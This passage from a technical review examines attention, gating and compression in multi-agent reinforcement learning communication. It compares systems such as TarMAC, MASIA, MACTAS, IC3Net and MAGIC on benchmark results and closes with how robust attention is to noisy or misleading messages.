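which is 0.961 for one match, 0.983 for two and 1.000 for seven. The receiver can easily tell that somebody matches, but hardly how many do. Equal scores would bring the count back, so attention could in principle play the game perfectly, but only by learning not to discriminate. This explanation remains untested, since Vanneste and colleagues analysed the messages of the averaging agents and not the weights of the attentive ones.

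The attentive agents also had more parameters to learn. Judging by the layer sizes in the experiment, the averaging network for 24 labels has just under 1,000 parameters, and the query, key and value layers add about 1,200. Attention trained more slowly in these experiments, so part of the gap may reflect unfinished training. Unfinished training could also explain why extra labels made attention perform worse even with only two incoming messages.

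The game is close to a best case for averaging. Every message matters equally, and episodes last only one step, so an agent cannot shift its attention between teammates as events unfold. The networks are tiny, and the team size never changes during training. By contrast, most of the messages a car receives as it approaches a junction concern cars it will never meet. Still, the game is a counterexample to the idea that a more flexible way of combining messages must be at least as good in practice.

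### MASIA learns to reconstruct the state

A second training signal might help if agents struggle to learn good weights from reward. *Efficient Multi-agent Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced MASIA, which trains its aggregator to reconstruct the full state of the environment.

1. Every agent broadcasts its observation.
2. An attention layer combines the observations, and a further network compresses the result into a single vector z, which is the same for the whole team.
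3. Each agent's "focusing network" computes a number between 0 and 1 for every position in z and multiplies the two. The agent then chooses an action from the result together with its own observation.

An agent in MASIA applies its own weights to parts of a shared summary, whereas a TarMAC agent weights senders. The MASIA weights need not add up to one.

During training, a decoder g tries to recover the true state s from the summary z, and the squared error ‖g(z) − s‖² is used to train the aggregator. Another network predicts z several steps ahead from the current z and the team's actions, and its prediction errors also train the aggregator. The whole system is still trained on the reward. After training, the agents don't need the true state.

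Guan and colleagues also tested whether too much information can hurt. They trained QMIX agents at the traffic junction with different fields of view. Agents that saw one cell around them learned better policies than agents that saw either nothing or the whole map. This result supports using the focusing network, which can suppress information an agent doesn't need.

MASIA matched or beat competing methods on eight maps in four environments, with five runs on each. The most informative comparison is on Hallway, where agents start at different positions in separate corridors and must all reach the goal at the same moment. QMIX, which ran without communication, failed there, and TarMAC did poorly or failed. A team in which every agent received every message, unfiltered, succeeded on the basic map. Guan and colleagues explain that the observations in Hallway contain hardly any redundancy, so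 there is little to filter out. As in the counting game, a receiver that learned to ignore a teammate would lose information it needed.

MASIA also succeeded in Hallway, which suggests that TarMAC's problem was learning its weights, not attention itself. The extra training signal isn't always necessary, though. In a later experiment with three agents, MACTAS solved a version of Hallway in every test with attention trained on reward alone.

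### MACTAS on randomised battles

Wojtala and colleagues tested MACTAS, which passes the agents' hidden states through transformer layers, on nine maps of SMACv2, a newer StarCraft benchmark. SMACv2 changes the types and starting positions of the units in every episode, so a team can't memorise one battle plan. On each map they combined MACTAS with VDN, QMIX and a third method of the same family, QPLEX, which gave 27 combinations of map and method. In 26 of them, adding MACTAS gave a higher average win rate than the same method without communication. The average gain over all 27 was about nine percentage points.

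They also ran MASIA and MAIC. In MAIC, an agent models its teammates and sends each one a message that adjusts that teammate's estimates of the possible actions. The table gives selected win rates with QMIX, as means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | No communication | MAIC | MASIA | MACTAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Terran units, 5 v 5 | 66.9 ± 2.8% | 66.9 ± 7.2% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 71.9 ± 3.1% |
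| Random Protoss units, 10 v 11 | 27.5 ± 14.0% | 33.8 ± 14.9% | 25.6 ± 7.8% | 42.5 ± 11.2% |
| 2 colossi v 64 zerglings | 98.8 ± 1.7% | 98.1 ± 2.8% | 17.5 ± 28.8% | 99.4 ± 1.4% |
| 27 marines v 30 marines | 75.6 ± 11.8% | 87.5 ± 7.0% | 93.1 ± 8.7% | 78.8 ± 12.6% |
| 6 hydralisks v 8 zealots | 20.0 ± 30.4% | 56.9 ± 20.1% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 86.9 ± 6.8% |
| Hallway, 3 agents | 1.8 ± 2.1% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |

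MACTAS did best on the two hardest battles with fixed armies and worse than both rivals on three easier ones. MASIA's results varied most. It won every test in Hallway and 93.1% of the big marine battles, but none of the randomised Terran battles, of which teams without communication won two thirds. Wojtala and colleagues suspected that randomisation was the cause, because reconstructing the whole state is much harder when the units keep changing. To check, they kept the armies and starting positions fixed throughout each training run on two of the 5 v 5 maps. MASIA then won 90.0% and 90.6% of battles, against 96.3% for MACTAS on both. Learning to reconstruct the state therefore seems to help most when the states are similar.

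These results are good evidence that attention-based communication works better than no communication. They provide little evidence about whether attention works better than averaging, because the experiments didn't include a version of MACTAS with equal weights. MACTAS also uses up to three transformer layers, each equivalent to a communication round and each containing an ordinary feed-forward network, so some of the gain could come from the repeated rounds or the feed-forward networks.

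The comparison of MACTAS with MAIC and MASIA also has problems. The experimenters chose the number and width of MACTAS's layers separately for different scenarios, but kept the settings from the original papers for MAIC and MASIA. Five runs of MAIC with QPLEX crashed because of numerical errors. The experimenters counted each crashed run at its last score, which was 0% every time, and this lowered MAIC's averages on four maps.

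### MCS learns several tasks at once

*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2025) introduces MCS, a system that trains a single model on several related tasks, some with different numbers of agents. Each agent's observation is a list of things in view, such as teammates, enemies or objects. A transformer turns this list into a message of ten numbers, whatever the task. Attention then gives every pair of sender and receiver a score between 0 and 1. The system drops messages that score below a threshold and multiplies the others by their scores.

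In MCS, a recurrent network combines the remaining messages one at a time, so their order can affect the result, unlike in TarMAC. The receiver then uses the combined message as a query over the things in its own view, which lets a message direct the receiver's attention to a particular enemy or object. During training, another network predicts the senders' actions from their messages, and this encourages agents to reveal what they are about to do.

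With six runs per series (four for football), MCS had the following average win rates:

- In two StarCraft series, MCS won 92% of battles between mixed armies of stalkers and zealots, compared with 55% for DT2GS, a multi-task method without communication. In the marine battles both won 69%.
- In simulated football, MCS won 79% and DT2GS 66%.
- In a grid game called AliceBob, one agent can pick up a diamond only while another stands on the button of the same colour. With two agents MCS won 98%, and RIT, another method without communication, won 100%. With three agents MCS won 99% and RIT 83%.

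The AliceBob figures reflect the task more than the communication, because each agent already perceives the relative position of every other agent and object, leaving little for messages to add. RIT's 83% has a standard deviation of 0.41 over six runs, which is what five perfect runs and one complete failure would give. A team without messages can evidently solve the three-agent game, though MCS solved it more reliably.

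Zhu and colleagues also trained MCS without the scores and the threshold, which is the closest either of these 2025 experiments comes to an averaging control. The agents then learned more slowly or won less often. Since both the weighting and the filtering were removed, we can't tell which of the two mattered. Removing the network that predicts actions, which isn't involved in how a receiver weights messages, had a similar effect.

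### Other reasons for a higher score

Both 2025 experiments use MAIC as a baseline, but its scores are hard to reconcile. In the battle of five marines against six, Wojtala and colleagues got a win rate of 76.9% from MAIC, while Zhu and colleagues got 0%. In a harder battle of stalkers and zealots, the figures were 71.9% and 0%. The experiments used different training procedures, and Zhu and colleagues attribute MAIC's failure to exploit successful episodes in AliceBob to the way it learns from batches of data. Even so, results this inconsistent make MAIC a poor basis for comparison, so the large margins of MCS over the other communicating methods deserve little weight. Its margins over DT2GS are more credible, because DT2GS worked well enough to match it in the marine battles.

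CommNet's results also differ between papers. Das and colleagues reported a success rate of 99.7% for it on the easy traffic junction. In *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran it on a junction with the same grid, number of cars and arrival rate, and got 71.5%, against 79.4% for TarMAC. When they added terms to the training objective that reward compact messages and discourage different agents from sending similar ones, CommNet rose to 99.8% and overtook TarMAC, which rose to 97.6%. They give no error margins, so the final difference of 2.2 points may be noise. CommNet's gain of 28 points from the change in training is several times larger than the gain from attention in any of the comparisons in the TarMAC paper.

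A bigger network can also raise scores by itself. Attention adds layers for queries and keys, and a team that trains for long enough may benefit from them whether or not it needs to select messages. In the short counting game, the extra layers seem to have hindered the team instead. The simplest control is to keep the attention network and fix every weight at 1/N, as Li, Zhou and colleagues did in their test with four predators.

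Message length can also differ between systems. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives CommNet messages of 64 numbers and TarMAC messages of 48, including the key. This difference probably matters less than the others, because TarMAC did well even when the value in each message was a single number.

A task that agents can solve without messages can't show which way of combining messages is better. Two colossi against 64 zerglings is such a task, because QMIX alone wins 98.8% of the time. Level-based foraging, a grid game in which agents must work together to pick up food, is another. All four systems that Wojtala and colleagues tried earned more than 90% of the possible reward. Hallway is a better test because the teams that didn't communicate almost always failed.

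### Do the weights fall where a person would expect?

Even where attention and averaging score equally, attention has a practical advantage, because an observer can see from the weights which messages an agent favoured. Das and colleagues mapped these weights on the hard traffic junction. The cars that drew the most attention were in the inner part of the grid, just past their first junction and not yet at the second. Cars tended to brake close to a junction or right before entering it. Both patterns are sensible, since cars between junctions can see the places where collisions happen.

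The weights in SHAPES also change as agents find their targets. In one episode with separate goals, agent 4 starts near red, and agents 1 and 2, who both need red, attend to its messages. When agent 1 finds red some steps later, both shift their attention to agent 1. By the end, all four agents have reached their targets and attend mainly to themselves. The experimenters chose to display this one episode, so it can't show how often the weights are wrong.

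*TarMAC: Targeted Multi-Agent Communication* also compares the number of cars present with the number a car attended to, counting every car whose weight exceeded 0.1. The rank correlation was 0.49. It rose to 0.53 when the cars attended to were counted three steps later, which the paper attributes to the time news of a new car takes to spread. The paper takes the correlation as evidence that TarMAC adapts to team size.

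The threshold of 0.1 makes this correlation hard to interpret. If a car weights all messages equally and up to nine other cars are present, every weight exceeds 0.1. The car would then seem to attend to all of them, and the number attended to would rise exactly with the number present. With ten or more, equal weights would all be 0.1 or less, and the number attended to would drop to zero. Because the weights add up to one, a car can never give more than nine others a weight above 0.1. A moderate positive correlation could therefore come from well-chosen weights or from nearly equal ones on a road that is often quiet.

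In MASIA, agents weight the parts of a shared summary. Guan and colleagues followed two cars at the traffic junction and found that their weights became nearly identical after step 15, when both cars were far from the crossing and in similar situations. They conclude that each agent extracts the information that suits its position. The similarity is weak evidence for that, because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs whether or not those outputs are useful.

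Even a high weight on the right message doesn't prove that the message influenced the receiver's action, because each message adds its weight multiplied by its value to the sum. A message with a weight of 0.64 and a value of zero contributes nothing, while one with a weight of 0.05 and a large value may determine the action. If two senders report the same thing, moving weight from one to the other changes nothing. Part of the sum may also have no effect on the later layers' output, particularly when the agent's own observation already determines its action, as when a car brakes for another car directly in front of it whatever the messages contain.

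A better test of whether an agent uses a message is to change or remove the message and see whether the agent acts differently. Wojtala and colleagues ran a similar test, cutting links between trained agents at random, but they measured win rates rather than individual actions. In the battle of two colossi against 64 zerglings, cutting links had no effect on the win rate. The softmax still gave the other colossus's message a positive weight whenever the link was up, so a map of those weights would have looked like communication.

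## Can agents learn when not to communicate?

Soft attention does not reduce traffic, because a receiver can only weight messages that have already arrived. Reducing traffic requires either a gate that lets an agent decide not to send or a communication graph with fewer links. It is hard to choose which messages or links to drop, because the sender doesn't know what the receiver has already seen and the receiver can't tell what it is missing.

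### ATOC opens a group for 15 steps

Jiang and Lu gave an early answer with ATOC, in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation*. The first half of an ATOC agent's policy network turns the agent's observation into 128 numbers that encode what it sees and what it intends to do. Every 15 steps, a small classifier uses these numbers to estimate the probability that communicating would help. If the agent decides to communicate, it forms a group with nearby agents that it can see, up to a fixed maximum, and the group lasts until the next decision. A recurrent network combines the members' numbers and returns a result to each member, which the member uses to choose an action. An agent that belongs to two groups carries information from one to the other.

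In their experiments, Jiang and Lu use a two-layer perceptron as the classifier they call an attention unit. It has no queries or keys, and its only input is the agent's own state. Wittner mistakenly describes it as a self-attention layer.

The classifier learns from the critic. For a group G, the training algorithm computes

ΔQ = (1/|G|) × Σ [Q(oⱼ, aⱼ) − Q(oⱼ, āⱼ)], with the sum running over every agent j in the group,

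where oⱼ is the agent's observation, aⱼ the action it took after communicating, āⱼ the action it would have taken alone, and Q the critic's estimate of future reward. After each episode, the algorithm rescales all the gains so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, and trains the classifier to predict the result. Gains of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 become 0, 0.25 and 1. So do gains of −0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, although communication did harm every time. The classifier therefore learns on which occasions communication helps most, but not whether it is worth having at all. The label also includes no charge for sending.

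In the main experiment, 50 agents had to occupy 50 landmarks without colliding, and each saw only its three nearest neighbours and four landmarks. The table shows averages over 30 test games. BiCNet links all the agents through a recurrent network.

| System | Mean reward | Collisions | Landmarks occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOC | −0.04 | 13 | 92% |
| ATOC, communication switched off after training | −0.22 | 47 | 40% |
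| Trained without communication | −0.14 | 32 | 22% |
| BiCNet | −0.52 | 51 | 16% |
| CommNet | −0.60 | 59 | 12% |

When Jiang and Lu moved the trained agents to a game with 100 agents and 100 landmarks, ATOC agents still occupied 89% of the landmarks. CommNet and BiCNet did worse than agents that never communicated, which fits the idea that irrelevant messages can do harm. But the gate may not explain ATOC's success, because ATOC agents also communicate only with neighbours and combine messages differently from CommNet, and the experiment had no version of ATOC with the gate always open. Jiang and Lu also give no message counts, so we don't know how much traffic the gate saved.

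In another of their tasks, 50 agents pushed a heavy ball to a target. ATOC scored 0.95 on a normalised scale, and agents trained without communication scored 0.50. Switching off ATOC's communication after training lowered its score only to 0.86, so four fifths of the benefit remained. Jiang and Lu suggest that communication makes training more stable, and that agents learn to anticipate each other through the gradients passed between them. In some tasks, agents may need to communicate mainly while they learn.

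### IC3Net's gate stays open among teammates

Singh and colleagues gave every IC3Net agent a gate that decides at each step. A small network reads the agent's hidden state hᵢ and outputs gᵢ, which is 1 for sending and 0 for silence at the next step. Agent j then receives

cⱼ = (1 / (N − 1)) × C × Σ gᵢhᵢ, with the sum running over every agent i except j,

where C is a learned matrix. The average still divides by all the other agents, including the silent ones. If only one of nine teammates sends a message, the receiver gets a ninth of it, so silence elsewhere does not make a warning stronger.

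To see what the gate learns, Singh and colleagues made the prey in predator-prey a learning agent too, and let it send messages to the predators. The prey earned a reward for every step it stayed free, and it learned not to send messages. Predators that competed with one another communicated rarely and stopped once they reached the prey. Predators that cooperated kept their gates open almost all the time. The researchers suggest fixing the gate open in cooperative tasks because this speeds up training.

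These results are to be expected when agents aren't penalised for sending messages. A competitor loses reward by revealing something useful, but a teammate loses nothing by sending a redundant message, so training on task reward does little to teach the gate to close. *When to Communicate* (2026) criticises IC3Net's gate as a black box that doesn't explicitly represent uncertainty. It proposes deciding whether to communicate by how much the agents' beliefs differ, measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.

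A gate and soft attention can work together. *TarMAC* replaced IC3Net's average with soft attention and kept the gate. With ten predators on a 20-by-20 grid, the combination took an average of 41.67 steps to finish an episode, compared with 52.4 for IC3Net alone and 76.5 for CommNet. A second communication round reduced the average to 35.57. These averages come from only three training runs, and the one-round improvement over IC3Net is about 1.6 times its standard error. *Multi-Agent Graph-Attention Communication and Teaming* (Niu, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) later ran the same task five times and found a larger gap, with 36.2 steps for the combination and 55.1 for IC3Net. Attention evidently helps a gated team in this task, but neither experiment shows that it made the gates close more often.

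### Training a yes-or-no choice

Backpropagation can't train a gate directly, because a choice between 0 and 1 has no useful derivative. ATOC avoids this by training its classifier to predict a label.

IC3Net trains its gate with REINFORCE, which treats sending a message as one more action. Suppose the gate's network outputs a number x, and the agent sends a message with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Let R be the reward that followed and b the reward the agent expected. REINFORCE changes x in proportion to (R − b)(1 − p) if the agent sent a message, and in proportion to −(R − b)p if it stayed silent. For example, if p = 0.6 and the agent sent a message and received a reward 2 higher than expected, x increases by 0.8 times the learning rate. The updates are correct on average but noisy, because R also depends on everything else the agents did.

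The Gumbel-softmax method lets the gate learn directly from the receiver's error. The gate gives each option a score, say 1 for sending and 0 for silence, and the method adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each. Picking the option with the larger total gives the same probabilities as a softmax over the original scores. If the noise is 0.2 and 0.5, the totals are 1.2 and 0.5, and the agent sends. For training, the method replaces this hard choice with a softmax of the totals divided by a temperature τ. At τ = 1, the softmax gives 0.668 for sending, and its derivative with respect to the sending score is 0.668 × 0.332, or about 0.22. At τ = 0.1, it gives 0.999, much closer to the hard choice's value of 1, but the derivative shrinks to about 0.009.

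The "straight-through" version uses the hard 0 or 1 to compute the agents' actions and the softmax's derivative to compute the gradient. This gradient is biased because it treats the gate as if it could be slightly open. But REINFORCE learns only from the choice the agent made, while the straight-through version can also estimate how an unsent message would have changed the receiver's error, because the simulator holds every message during training.

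### Choosing links as well as moments

IC3Net's gate sends an agent's message to everyone or to no one. *Multi-Agent Game Abstraction via Graph Attention Neural Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced G2ANet, which decides separately for every pair of agents whether to keep the link between them. Softmax weights are only relative and never reach zero, so G2ANet cuts links in a separate stage before it applies soft attention. For agent i, a recurrent network reads the pairs (hᵢ, hⱼ) for all other agents j, in both directions, so that each decision can take the whole team into account. A Gumbel-softmax turns each output into a 0, which cuts the link, or a 1, which keeps it. Soft attention then weights the messages on the remaining links. GA-Comm is the version of G2ANet that uses this mechanism for communication; another version uses it in the critic.

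MAGIC, by Niu and colleagues, has a "scheduler" that does a similar job. It encodes all the agents' messages with an attention layer, joins the results in pairs, and passes each pair through a small network and a Gumbel-softmax. The output is a directed graph, so agent 1 may send to agent 2 without receiving anything back. Each communication round can have a different graph.

The two systems differ in whether the remaining weights still add up to 1 after a link is cut. In the worked example, senders A, B and C had scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the gate cuts A, Liu and colleagues' formula multiplies A's score by zero inside the exponential, so A's score becomes 0 and A still gets a weight of 0.212. The system then multiplies that weight by zero, which leaves B with 0.576 and C with 0.212, a total of 0.788. MAGIC multiplies the exponential itself by the gate, which removes A from the softmax.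 B then gets 0.731 and C gets 0.269, a total of 1.

To decide whether agent j should send its state to agent i, G2ANet needs both agents' states, and MAGIC needs the messages of the whole team. This information is available directly in a simulator, but on real robots some machine would have to collect it before the agents could decide not to transmit it. Cutting a link therefore reduces what the receiver has to process but doesn't necessarily reduce traffic. ATOC's and IC3Net's gates avoid this problem by reading only the sender's own state, but this means they can't take the receiver's needs into account.

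CommFormer avoids the problem by settling the communication graph during training, so agents need no extra exchange afterwards to find out who may send. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication from Graph Modeling Perspective* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) treats the search for a graph as a two-level optimisation, learning the graph's links and the weights of the networks that use it at the same time. The finished graph acts as a mask, so that each agent receives messages only along its links, and attention weights those messages. CommFormer performed about as well as methods that let every agent hear every other. The drawback is that a fixed link remains in use even when it has nothing useful to carry.

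A follow-up, *Communication Learning in Multi-Agent Systems from Graph Modeling Perspective* (2024), adds a gate that lets each agent decide, from its current observation, whether to accept a message that the graph allows. Because the receiver makes this decision, the gate reduces traffic only if the sender learns of the decision before sending.

### Measures of redundancy can disagree

Researchers measure savings in several ways:

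- Messages sent: the number of transmissions from one agent to another in an episode. A broadcast to nine teammates usually counts as nine, although a radio might need to transmit it only once.
- Graph density: the share of possible links that the agents use.
- Bits sent: the number of messages multiplied by the length of each in bits.
- Reward per message: the improvement due to communication, divided by the number of messages or the graph density.

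Zhang and colleagues counted the messages sent by five systems in a predator-prey task with five agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Their own system learns a directed graph without loops, in which agents earlier in the order inform later ones. HetNet is designed for teams whose members have different roles. The last column of the table shows messages per step.

| System | Steps to finish | Messages per episode | Messages per step |
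|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 13.51 | 331 | 24.5 |
| HetNet | 14.33 | 249 | 17.4 |
| Loop-free graph | 16.31 | 98 | 6.0 |
| IC3Net | 25.62 | 343 | 13.4 |

MAGIC finishes fastest. The loop-free graph sends the fewest messages, 70% fewer than MAGIC, but takes 21% more steps. IC3Net sends fewer messages per step than MAGIC but slightly more per episode, because its agents take almost twice as long to find the prey. In a second task, where agents have different roles, the loop-free graph is best on both measures, with 20.43 steps and 138 messages, compared with 25.87 steps and 435 messages for HetNet.

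Niu and colleagues report that MAGIC communicates 27.4% more efficiently on average than competing systems. They tested each system with three predators on a 5-by-5 grid and defined efficiency as the number of steps saved compared with a version that could not communicate, divided by graph density.

| System | Density | Steps | Steps saved | Steps saved / density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.644 | 8.50 | 7.56 | 11.74 |
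| GA-Comm | 0.514 | 9.33 | 5.87 | 11.39 |
| IC3Net | 0.638 | 9.21 | 6.42 | 10.06 |
| CommNet | 0.667 | 9.22 | 6.46 | 9.68 |
| IC3Net with TarMAC | 0.856 | 9.38 | 5.96 | 6.96 |

The 27.4% is an average of four margins: 69% over IC3Net with TarMAC, 21% over CommNet, 17% over IC3Net and 3% over GA-Comm. GA-Comm used a sparser graph than MAGIC, and its lower ratio depends on the choice of baseline. Adding the steps saved to the steps taken gives 16.1 steps for MAGIC's silent version and 15.2 for GA-Comm's, so MAGIC's ratio benefits from a slower baseline. If both started from 15.2 steps, MAGIC's ratio would be 10.4, below GA-Comm's 11.4. GA-Comm would also have the higher ratio if both started from 16.1.

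The densities are also hard to compare. In CommNet, every agent always sends to every other agent, yet the density is 0.667. This equals the six messages between three agents divided by nine possible pairs, three of which pair an agent with itself. MAGIC's graph can include these self-links, which add no traffic. Its density of 0.644 could therefore mean that it used nearly all six links between agents, or fewer than half of them.

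You also can't tell whether two agents are reporting the same thing by counting messages or links. Zhang and colleagues propose two measures of message content, both relative to task performance. One uses the entropy of the values within a message, which is low when the message is compact, and the other uses the average cosine similarity between different agents' messages, which is low when the messages point in different directions. Both measures fell during training in CommNet, IC3Net, TarMAC, GA-Comm and MAGIC, even before the experimenters added them to the training objective. They are only rough guides to redundancy. An agent that repeats one compact message at every step scores well on entropy, and two agents may report the same car in quite different vectors.

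### How far traffic can fall

Vijay and colleagues gave agents a direct reason to be quiet in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, ECNet, subtracts a penalty λ for every message:

R = R_env − λ × (number of messages sent).

In the simplest test, one of five agents knows a secret action that earns a reward at every step, and it needs to tell the other four only once, which counts as four messages. Sending at every opportunity took 76 messages per agent. With an IC3Net gate and no penalty, the agent with the secret sent 64 messages and each of the others sent 46, although they had nothing to report. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent with the secret sent 6.5 messages and the others sent none. The receivers' average reward was 17.1 with the penalty and 18.1 with IC3Net, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

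A penalty can also stop agents from learning to communicate at all. Early in training their messages are meaningless, so agents do best by staying silent, and an agent that stays silent never learns to send useful messages. Vijay and colleagues therefore applied the penalty in only half of the training episodes and told the agents when it applied. They also let a receiver reuse the last message from a sender that had gone silent.

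In their predator-prey task, ten agents on a 20-by-20 grid must all be on the prey's cell at the same time. The results below are for gates trained with the Gumbel-softmax.

| System | Success rate | Messages per agent |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 14 ± 6% | 0 |
| TarMAC, always sending | 81 ± 7% | 711 |
| TarMAC, low penalty | 83 ± 5% | 182 |
| TarMAC, high penalty | 21 ± 7% | 7 |
| CommNet, always sending | 79 ± 7% | 711 |
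| CommNet, low penalty | 50 ± 8% | 89 |
| CommNet, high penalty | 59 ± 8% | 25 |

TarMAC performed no worse with 74% less traffic, but at 1% of full traffic it did little better than a team without communication. With REINFORCE gates and 72 messages, about a tenth of the full number, it succeeded 66% of the time. Performance therefore seems to start falling between a quarter and a tenth of full traffic, at least in this task. Vijay and colleagues tuned the penalties to reach the trade-offs they wanted, so a team with an untuned penalty might do worse.

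Gating did not always work better with attention than without it. CommNet succeeded more often with 25 messages than TarMAC did with 7, and TarMAC failed to train with the low penalty unless receivers could reuse old messages. In the secret game, TarMAC was the weakest of three ways to combine messages. Vijay and colleagues suspect that the softmax interferes with gating, since closing one gate changes the weights of all other messages. A variant that gives each message an independent weight between 0 and 1 worked best in the secret game but did worse than TarMAC in predator-prey.

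A gate can remove some redundant messages without learning anything. In a navigation task, two agents each know only the other's destination, which can move. They took 14.8 steps to arrive when they sent messages at every step, and 18.7 when a gate opened at random half the time. With ECNet's learned gate, they took 16.4 steps while sending 29% of the time and 17.9 steps while sending 16% of the time. With random gates at nearly the same rates, they took 22.2 and 29.4 steps, so the gap between learned and random gates widened as messages became scarcer. A claim that a gate halves traffic with little loss of performance therefore needs a random gate for comparison.

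Cutting links can even improve performance. In simulated football, with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, MAGIC scored in 98.2 ± 1.0% of episodes with its scheduler and 91.0 ± 4.6% without it. If those margins are standard errors, the difference is only about one and a half times its own standard error. MAGIC's good results at the traffic junction provide no evidence about scheduling, because Niu and colleagues let all the agents communicate in that task.

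CommFormer's follow-up reports a 100% win rate on an easy StarCraft map even when each agent could communicate with only one other. The map may require little communication. Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025) left StarCraft out of their tests in *Learning What to Say and How Precisely* because agents can win many of its battles without communicating.

### Fewer bits per message

A gate reduces the number of messages but not their size. Systems such as TarMAC normally use 32 bits per number, so a message of 48 numbers takes 1,536 bits. Kapoor and colleagues let agents learn how precisely to send each number. The sender and receiver draw the same random number ε from synchronised generators. The sender adds ε to its value z, finds which interval of width δ contains the sum, and sends only that interval's whole-number label. The receiver takes the middle of the interval and subtracts ε.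 With δ = 1, z = 3.2 and ε = 0.4, the sum is 3.6, which lies in interval 3, so the receiver computes 3.5 − 0.4 = 3.1.

The receiver's error is random and independent of z, so during training the channel acts as added noise, and gradients pass through it without bias. Larger labels need more bits, so the training objective includes a penalty of log₂(2|z|/δ + 1) for each number, about 2.9 bits in the example. An agent can use fewer bits by keeping its numbers close to zero unless precision matters.

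In a test with one speaker, one listener and six possible goals, the speaker learned to use 0.25 bits on average for the most common goal and about 16 for the rarest, with an overall average of 4.75. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with 6 bits for a fixed code for all 64 grid cells. A fixed code for the six goals would need only 3 bits, so the learned code was far from optimal. As the experimenters raised the penalty for each bit, the agents at first cut their use from 110 to 90 bits per episode without any failures. When a higher penalty forced them down to a few bits, they succeeded only 55% of the time.

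Kapoor and colleagues then added the method to IC3Net, TarMAC, GA-Comm and MAGIC in six settings: two versions each of traffic junction, predator-prey and football. It reduced the number of bits sent by a factor of 9 to 47 in all 24 combinations. Success rates usually showed no statistically significant change, but the uncertainty was often very large. For TarMAC in one football game, the 95% interval ran from a relative loss of 82% to a gain of 351%. Results were clearer in the hard traffic junction, where IC3Net's success rate rose by 6% in relative terms with 37 times fewer bits, while TarMAC's fell by 5.8% with 12 times fewer.

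A team of plain transformers, without any gate or scheduler, cut the bits it sent on the hard junction by a factor of about 180,000 with no measurable loss, so its original messages must have contained almost nothing the team needed. Such large factors overstate the saving on a real network, where an ordinary internet packet also carries a header of at least 224 bits. If TarMAC's 1,536-bit message shrinks twelvefold to 128 bits, the whole packet shrinks only fivefold, from 1,760 bits to 352. Closing a gate would save all 1,760 bits, because no packet is sent.

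## Does attention protect a team from bad messages?

Almost all the teams described so far received each message exactly as its sender wrote it. Real radio links lose packets, sensors fail, and an intruder may take over a teammate. Wittner expects attention to help, because agents can learn to weight messages and "filter out irrelevant or noisy data". But a false message can still be relevant. A false report that a junction is clear bears directly on what an approaching car should do, so a receiver that judges only relevance would give it a high weight.

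### Five kinds of fault

Researchers use "robust" for several different faults, and a team that copes with one may fail with another.

- Random noise changes the numbers in a message without any aim. A car sends 1.0 and its neighbour receives 1.3.
- Loss and delay leave the content alone, but the message arrives late or never.
- Lossy compression shortens a message to fit the channel, and the receiver rebuilds only an approximation.
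- A broken sender transmits wrong information by accident, for example because its sensor has frozen.
- A misleading sender chooses messages that make the team fail. It may be a hijacked teammate or an outsider who replaces messages on the way.

Noise on a digital link mostly causes packet loss. Each packet carries an error-detecting code, and the receiver discards any packet that fails the check (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*). Experiments that add noise to the numbers in a message are therefore a better model of a poor sensor than of a poor radio.

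Most remedies for lost and delayed messages don't involve attention. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) lists several: dropping messages at random during training, keeping the last message in a buffer, and learning how long to wait for a late one. Wittner describes imperfect communication, such as delay, as important but less studied so far.

### How far can one message move the receiver?

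Attention could protect a team because agents learn how much weight to give each message. If a sender's messages often mislead a receiver during training, giving them weight increases the receiver's error, so training lowers their scores. A receiver that averages its messages gives them all the same weight, including the misleading ones.

Attention protects a team from bad messages only if such messages occur during training and the receiver can recognise them by their keys. In TarMAC, a message's weight depends on the receiver's query and the sender's key, not on the value being sent. If a fault changes one value by Δ but leaves its key unchanged, the weights stay the same and the aggregated input shifts by αΔ, where α is the weight of that message. If the receiver instead averaged n messages equally, the input would shift by Δ/n.

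In the worked example with three senders, A had a weight of 0.665 and C a weight of 0.090. An error of 3 in A's value would move the input by 2.0, and the same error in C's value would move it by 0.27. Under averaging, either error would move it by 1.0. So attention reduces the damage from messages the receiver gives little weight and increases the damage from the one it relies on most.

Attention has a more mixed effect when every message contains random noise. If ten values carry independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in their weighted sum is σ√(Σα²), where α are the attention weights. Equal weights reduce it to 0.32σ, the minimum, while a weight of 0.94 on one message leaves 0.94σ. Averaging is therefore better when all ten teammates report the same thing. But if only one of them has the information the receiver needs, averaging weakens that information more than the noise,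 and attention gives a signal-to-noise ratio roughly three times higher.

A sender can do more harm if it also controls its key. With ten messages of equal score, each has a weight of 0.10. Raising one score by 5 multiplies its exponential by about 148, so its weight becomes 148/(148 + 9), or 0.94. Under plain averaging, the weight would stay at 0.10. TarMAC's formulas don't cap the score, which is a dot product and can grow with the length of the key. If all values lie between −1 and 1, one sender in ten can move an average by at most 0.2, but it can move the input of a receiver that uses attention by almost 2.

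Averaging offers no protection either if the values have no limit, since one huge number can dominate the mean. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) gives an extreme example from federated learning, where agents pool what they have learned instead of exchanging messages before they act. With a plain mean, a corruption fraction of 0.1% made the result unusable. Replacing the mean with a robust estimator kept learning stable.

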